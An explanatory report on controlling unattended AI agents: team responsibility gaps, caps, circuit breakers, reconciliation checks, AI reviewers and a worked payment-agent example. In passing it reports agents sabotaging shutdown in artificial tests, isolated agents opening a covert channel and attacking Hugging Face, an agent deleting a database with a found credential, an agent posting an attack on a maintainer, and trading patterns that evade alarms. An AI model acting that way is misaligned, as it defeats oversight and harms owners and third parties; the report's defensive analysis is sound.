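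The teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do, and neither does a team's good result on a different task.

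An AI reader searched the transcripts for an explanation. Agents in teams mostly stayed within their assigned parts. They tested the finished program on real data less often, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents caught more cases than teams by 24 points, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This pattern fits the explanation that nobody took responsibility, but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random.

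In one version of the experiment, the manager had to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. Naming this safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, which closed the gap. A written safety specification alone added 15 points, and the two together added 32. The lead alone gave uneven results on some models, while the combination was the most reliable. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

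With a named lead, the team caught more cases but spent more money, because catching cases and limiting spending were conflicting goals. Naming a lead therefore changed the team's priorities and didn't necessarily produce a better program. An owner should check that the lead's priorities match their own.

The news task gave weaker support for the explanation. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, above those of a single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

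If three agents split the invoice job, with one listing the debts, one writing the reminders and one sending them, each could do its part correctly and the team could still email customers who had already paid. On this evidence, adding a fourth agent to review each part would help less than having one agent check the finished emails against the payments, with the power to hold the emails back.

### Untested controls and the limits of simulation

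Researchers have compared runs with and without pre-action checks, hard caps, throttles and circuit breakers, although the throttle tests used ordinary trading programs more than AI agents. No such comparisons seem to exist for kill switches, reconciliation checks or dead-man's switches on unattended agents.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs one approval for a series of experiments and then works within a fixed budget. Its emergency stop blocks further submissions and freezes the agent's wake-ups until a person releases them. Without the freeze, the agent's timer could restart it half an hour after someone stopped it.

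Simple drills may be enough for the untested controls. An owner can press the kill switch during a practice run to see whether the agent still sends anything, or turn off the agent's computer to see whether the dead-man's switch raises an alarm. These drills show whether the controls work, but not whether a person would press the kill switch in time.

Most of the simulations are also much shorter than real use. Trading sessions lasted 12 minutes and simulated markets ran for an hour, so they could not include an expired password, a growing memory file or an owner who stopped reading the reports after a month. However, Zhang and colleagues' agents carried their notes into a new conversation, and Ma and colleagues tested repeated false claims over ten sessions.

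*TradeGauntlet* directly tests how well simulated results carry over to more realistic conditions. Nandi and colleagues used a search program to look for deceptive ways to trade that set off no alerts. On calm, simulated prices, it found patterns that stayed undetected in every test. The researchers then took the patterns that had evaded detection without any limits and replayed them on real price movements from one day in 2012. Between 16 and 23 of every 30 sessions set off an alert. The alarms therefore performed worse in simulation than on real prices, but a control tuned on calm test data could just as easily perform better in testing than in real use.

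## Arguments about which controls carry over, with a worked example

For controls that no experiment has tested, the case depends partly on argument, and most of the arguments start from markets.

### The case for borrowing from markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for groups of AI agents, similar to those in stock markets. They expect large numbers of agents to trade services with each other. They want this trading to happen inside a controlled market, where software monitors the whole group for signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

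The response would come in tiers. For a minor problem, the market would raise the cost of each transaction for particular agents or limit how often they could call other services. For a severe one, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the problem had been analyzed, classified and, if necessary, contained. This is stricter than a 15-minute stock market halt, which ends on schedule even if the cause is still unknown.

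Tiered responses reduce the harm of acting on weak evidence. If a false alarm only slows one agent for an hour, the threshold for acting can be low, but pausing every agent requires a much higher one.

A July 2026 case suggests that monitoring agents as a group could catch unauthorized communication between them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but set up their own message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since isolated agents should exchange no messages, a circuit breaker that counted messages between them could have paused the test at the first one. But the counter would have had to cover the message board, a channel that nobody planned.

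Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This supports the comparison with markets, where a limit or pause can also work before anyone finds the cause.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When stopping was possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to do it. This supports building in those means beforehand, but doesn't favour market-style controls over others.

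Tomašev and colleagues propose a design without testing it, and say it concerns future networks more than today's agents. They also propose hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents, which should weaken any magnet effect, in which agents rush to act before a halt.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Brokers can total orders in dollars, block them at the single point where they enter the exchange, and often cancel them before they execute. Other actions differ on all three points.

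| Action | Unit of measure | Where a limit can apply | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Shares and dollars | Broker and exchange | Yes, until it trades |
| Payment | Dollars | Bank or payment service | Sometimes, until it clears |
| Email | Number of emails, a poor guide to harm | Outgoing mail server | No |
| Deletion | Number of records, a rough guide to harm | Database or storage service | Yes, if a separate backup exists |
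| Code change | Files or lines, a poor guide to harm | Code repository | The code, yes; its effects while running, often not |

The most serious difference is that agents' actions have no common unit of risk. Counting emails, for example, doesn't measure how risky they are, because two hundred may be harmless while a single one could send the customer list to a stranger. One response is to put a price on each action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes deducting a "risk toll" from a budget for every action with outside effects. If the budget can't cover the toll, the software would block the action, replace it with a safe default or ask a person.

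*Insuring Every Action* (2026) tested this in a simulation of a customer service agent that handled refunds, coupons, address changes and account deletions. Without limits, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap lowered it only to $287 and left the agent about 75% of its authority. The pricing system lowered it to $147 with a budget that left the agent 77% of its authority, and to $13 with a much smaller budget that left 20%.

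So a cap on amounts can miss most of the harm, and prices can do better. However, the simulation had only five scenarios, and the researchers chose the losses themselves. In a real company, somebody would have to estimate in advance what deleting the wrong customer's account would cost.

An owner can also set limits in several units at once. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, suggests separate budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and the risk of a harmful change. When any budget runs out, the agent has to stop, ask for help or undo its work. Wang and Saxena note that hospitals already block out-of-range drug doses when a doctor enters them. A numeric limit can separate dangerous doses from safe ones, but it can't identify an email to the wrong person, so the owner of an agent that sends email needs a list of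 permitted recipients or a check that reads the text.

The second difference, the lack of a licensed gateway, is easier to answer. Perez points out that a model only produces text, and an ordinary program has to turn that text into actions. Revoking that program's password therefore cuts off its access whatever the model writes. The bank, mail server or database can refuse actions much as a broker can.

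*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes such a gateway for financial agents. Staff write a limit in English, such as no trade above 10% of the day's available capital. An AI system translates the limit into Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, and the gateway allows a trade only if Lean can prove that the trade is within the limit. The check is very reliable, but the translation may be wrong, and Rashie acknowledges that an attacker could corrupt it. A legal requirement to have a gateway doesn't guarantee a working one either, since Knight Capital lost $460 million with the Market Access Rule already in force.

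A gateway controls only the actions that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a credential it had found in the code, and an agent blocked from emailing a document might post it on Slack. Tomašev and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a closed market with controlled exits, but the owner of an office agent has to find and close the other routes one by one.

Delays can make some actions reversible. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend clearance periods during which either side can cancel a deal. A mail server could similarly hold messages for 15 minutes, and a storage service could keep deleted files for a month. At night, a short delay is useful only if a program checks what is waiting. Cancelling gets much harder once another company has acted on a message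 or a deal, for example by shipping goods.

### A limit on the loss

Where harm has a unit and every action passes through a gateway, the owner can calculate the most a fault could cost before it stops. The loss is at most the smaller of two amounts:

- the hard cap
- rate × harm per action × (time to detect + time to stop)

A throttle lowers the rate, an alarm shortens the time to detect a fault, and a kill switch shortens the time to stop the agent. A hard cap works even if nobody detects the fault, which makes it especially useful at night.

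The calculation holds only if the agent can't get around the limits and the harm from one action has a known maximum. The cap must also cover the whole period. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that a limit on each call doesn't limit the total, because the agent can make more calls. It also recommends reserving a small part of the budget so that an agent that reaches its limit can still report what it left undone.

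### A payment agent from 22:00 to 07:00

An imaginary agent pays a company's suppliers. It runs every 15 minutes from 22:00, with the last run at 06:45, and makes up to 20 payments of $400 per run. One night, a fault makes it treat old invoices as unpaid. By morning, it can make 36 runs and lose 36 × 20 × $400 = $288,000. With a hard cap of 40 payments a night, the bank refuses everything after the second run, and the loss is at most $16,000.

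Suppose there is no cap, but an alarm sounds ten minutes after the first run and a person needs another 30 minutes to wake up and stop the agent. At an average of $32,000 an hour, the agent would pay out about $21,300 in those 40 minutes. It would actually pay out $24,000, because it pays in bursts and three full runs start before 22:40. The calculation must therefore use the most the agent can do in that time, not its average rate.

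A reconciliation check compares the bank's record of payments with a list of invoices that staff approved that day. If it runs right after each batch and pauses the agent at the first mismatch, the loss is at most $8,000, from a single run. If the bank holds each batch until the check has passed, the check becomes a pre-action check, and the mistaken payments never go out.

The reconciliation check also catches errors too small to reach the cap. Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent to send three payments a night to the wrong account, and nobody notices for 30 nights.

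| Controls | Runaway fault, one night | Three wrong payments a night |
|---|---|---|
| None | $288,000 | $36,000 |
| Cap of 40 payments | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| Reconciliation after each run | $8,000 | At most $1,200 |
| Both | $8,000 | At most $1,200 |

The slow fraud costs more than twice as much as the runaway fault under the cap. The check finds the fraud only if it compares account numbers as well as amounts, and only if the approved account numbers come from a record the agent can't change. The cap is still worth having, because it limits the loss to $16,000 on a night when the check is broken.

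Caps can fail too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that its own system didn't enforce its spending limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The fault was found by asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement. The payment agent's owner can run a similar check by attempting a 41st payment in a test account and confirming that the bank refuses it.

### The price of false stops

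A cap also stops the agent on some nights when nothing is wrong. Suppose the number of payments a night follows a normal distribution with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, so that about two nights in three have between 20 and 30. A cap of 40 is three standard deviations above the average, and the company will have more than 40 payments on about one night in 740.

| Cap | Most a runaway fault can cost | Nights with a false stop |
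|---|---|---|
| 35 | $14,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 40 | $16,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 45 | $18,000 | 1 in 31,600 |

Suppose each false stop costs $100 in staff time and late fees. Lowering the cap from 45 to 40 adds one false stop every two years, or about $50 a year, and saves $2,000 whenever a runaway fault occurs. That change pays for itself if such faults happen more often than about once every 40 years. Lowering the cap again to 35 costs about $780 a year for the same saving, which is worthwhile only if these faults happen at least once every two or three years.

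Real payments have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so extreme nights are more common. If many bills fall due on the last day of the month and the average that night is 45, the cap of 40 will stop the agent at about ten month-ends a year. The owner can avoid this by having a person set a higher month-end cap in advance.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. If a runaway fault happens once in ten years, the unchecked agent's expected loss is $28,800 a year, so the owner should spend at most about $10,600 a year on controls. Once the cap is in place, the expected loss from this fault falls to $1,600 a year and the limit for further protection falls to about $590, which is too little to pay someone to watch the agent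 overnight. These figures are only a rough guide, because the result depends on assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a loss, whereas a cap reduces the size of one.

### Overlapping runs, retries and a safe stop

An agent that runs every 15 minutes can start a new run before the last one has finished. If the 22:00 run is slow, the 22:15 run may find the same invoices still marked unpaid and pay them again. The usual remedy is a lock, a marker that a run must claim before it starts and release when it ends. If a run crashes without releasing the lock, no later run can start, so the owner also needs a dead-man's switch, which sends an alert when an expected run doesn't complete.

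Two runs can also exceed a cap together. If both read the count as 39 and each makes a payment, the total is 41. To prevent this, the payment service has to keep the count and reserve a place for each payment before sending it.

Retries can cause double payments even when only one run is active. Suppose the agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the money left, so it tries again. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Ordinary software should create the key from the invoice number, because if the model generates a new key for each attempt, the service will treat every retry as a new payment.

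The owner should also limit the number of retries. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows that allowing more attempts never lowers the chance of harm, so a limit on acceptable risk also sets the maximum number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a 20% chance of ending the task for any reason, harm included. The chance of harm within *K* attempts is then (0.1% ÷ 20%) × (1 − 0.8^*K*). Four attempts give 0.295% and five give 0.336%, so an owner who accepts at most 0.3% should allow four.

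Stopping the agent doesn't complete or cancel the actions it has already started. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent, so staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. For the payment agent, the software should first block new payments, then cancel any that are waiting, and then turn off the schedule. It should mark every invoice as paid, unpaid or uncertain, and a person should check the uncertain ones with the bank.

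If the gateway loses contact with the program that counts payments, it should refuse all payments until contact returns. This suits a payment agent, because most suppliers can wait until morning. An agent that keeps a hospital's systems running might need the opposite rule.

The owner also has to control who can stop the agent. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop command should require proof of identity and should never give the sender new powers.

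Restarting the agent also needs a plan. After an overnight stop, it will have 25 delayed payments and about 25 new ones, which together exceed the cap of 40. A person can approve the backlog as a separate batch, so nobody has to raise the cap and remember to lower it again.

### Many agents woken by one event

Suppose the company has 50 of these agents, one for each subsidiary, and they all start when the head office publishes a new list of invoices. If the list is wrong, each agent can spend up to its $16,000 cap, so the company can lose 50 × $16,000 = $800,000 even if every cap works as intended.

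Staggered starts reduce the damage if something checks the early results. If all 50 agents start at once and each makes 20 payments, the company loses $400,000 within minutes. If the starts are spread evenly over an hour and a check finds the mistake after ten minutes, only nine agents have started and the loss is $72,000. Without the check, the company still loses $400,000, but over about an hour.

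In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, slower selling gives buyers time to respond. Even there, splitting each agent's sale into four smaller orders prevented a crash after the false headline with 200 agents but not with 400.

If the subsidiaries' busy nights are unrelated, high volume at some is partly offset by low volume at others, and the standard deviation of the group's total is only about 35 payments. A shared cap for the whole group, set three standard deviations above the average, would then be about 1,356 payments, or $542,000, well below the $800,000 that the separate caps allow. But if every subsidiary is busy on the same nights, the standard deviation is 250, and the shared cap rises to 2,000 payments, or $800,000. An event that triggers every agent at once tends to make their activity rise together, so the owner should estimate the shared cap from the group's past totals.

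Agents that belong to different owners can also trigger each other. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many customers use agents to find the cheapest energy or insurance. One seller cuts its price slightly and thousands of agents switch to it. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. No single owner can see this pattern or stop it. They recommend that the market's operator require a delay between an agent's decision and the switch, and use tiered circuit breakers if too many agents switch together.

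Pausing the whole group requires one signal that reaches every agent and someone with the authority to send it. Otherwise agents stop at different times, as trading firms did in the flash crash, and those still running have to deal with the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues add that the system must track tasks that agents pass to one another, or the work will continue elsewhere after the agent that handed it off has stopped. The owner can arrange all of this within one company, but it is much harder between companies because, as Perez observes, the developer, the user and the infrastructure provider can each stop only part of the system.

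### Four positions on what should come first

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about which control to rely on most.

Supporters of external limits would rely on caps, throttles and narrow permissions that the agent can't change, because these work whether or not the model complies. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and he notes that such resistance seems much less common in realistic ones. External limits also work against ordinary bugs, which are probably a more frequent problem for a payment agent.

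External limits do little to prevent a single harmful act of normal size, such as the post attacking a matplotlib maintainer. A ban on all posting would have prevented it, but would also have blocked every useful post.

People who prefer human approval for irreversible acts have an answer to this, which is that a person can read the post. The paid testers who let most dangerous commands through showed that approval is weaker when requests are frequent. Reid and colleagues recommend approval for consequential actions but accept that it makes a system slower and harder to expand. For the payment agent, the delay matters little. Few suppliers need their money at 3:00 a.m., so the agent can prepare the payments overnight and a person can approve them as one batch at 7:00. A security agent that has to disconnect an infected computer can't wait that long.

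A second AI can review every action an agent takes, at any hour. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers. They blocked 93% to 98.5% of malicious actions that came from hidden instructions or poisoned reference material, but malicious plug-ins were harder to catch. The best reviewer that could run on a company's own computers blocked 98% of malicious actions overall, but also about 10% to 20% of legitimate ones.

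At that rate, the reviewer would wrongly block between two and five of the payment agent's 25 payments on a normal night. If one action in 100 were malicious, only 5% to 9% of the reviewer's alarms would be real. Ge gives 22.7%, which would require a false alarm rate of about 3%. Two reviewers in sequence lowered the false alarm rate to between 1.9% and 6.7% and still blocked about 92% of malicious actions. The test attackers didn't know which model was reviewing them, so a determined attacker might do better. The benchmark measured attacks, so it doesn't show how well a reviewer would notice a mistake such as paying an old invoice.

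The most restrictive position is that agents should not act unattended where the stakes are high. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow as they hand over more control, and argues for "semi-autonomous" systems that leave some control with a person. The paper opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, a narrower category than its title suggests. A payment agent subject to a bank's cap does not fit that description, but a coding agent with full internet access and permission to change live systems comes much closer.

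The loss calculation partly supports this position. It works for the payment agent because no payment exceeds $400. If one action can erase a company's only copy of its records or shut down a water plant, even a cap of one action is too high. Testing is also unlikely to show that such a failure is rare enough, because that would take more runs than most owners can carry out.

The main objection is that leaving a job undone overnight can also be dangerous. Hugging Face's agents helped its security team detect and stop the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Anyone writing a rule against unattended action would have to decide whether a defensive agent may disconnect a server at 3:00 a.m. when nobody answers the phone. If the server can be reconnected in the morning, supporters of external limits would allow it but cap the number of servers the agent may disconnect. If disconnecting it could cut off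 a hospital, supporters of the most restrictive position would require a person on duty, whom the hospital would have to pay.
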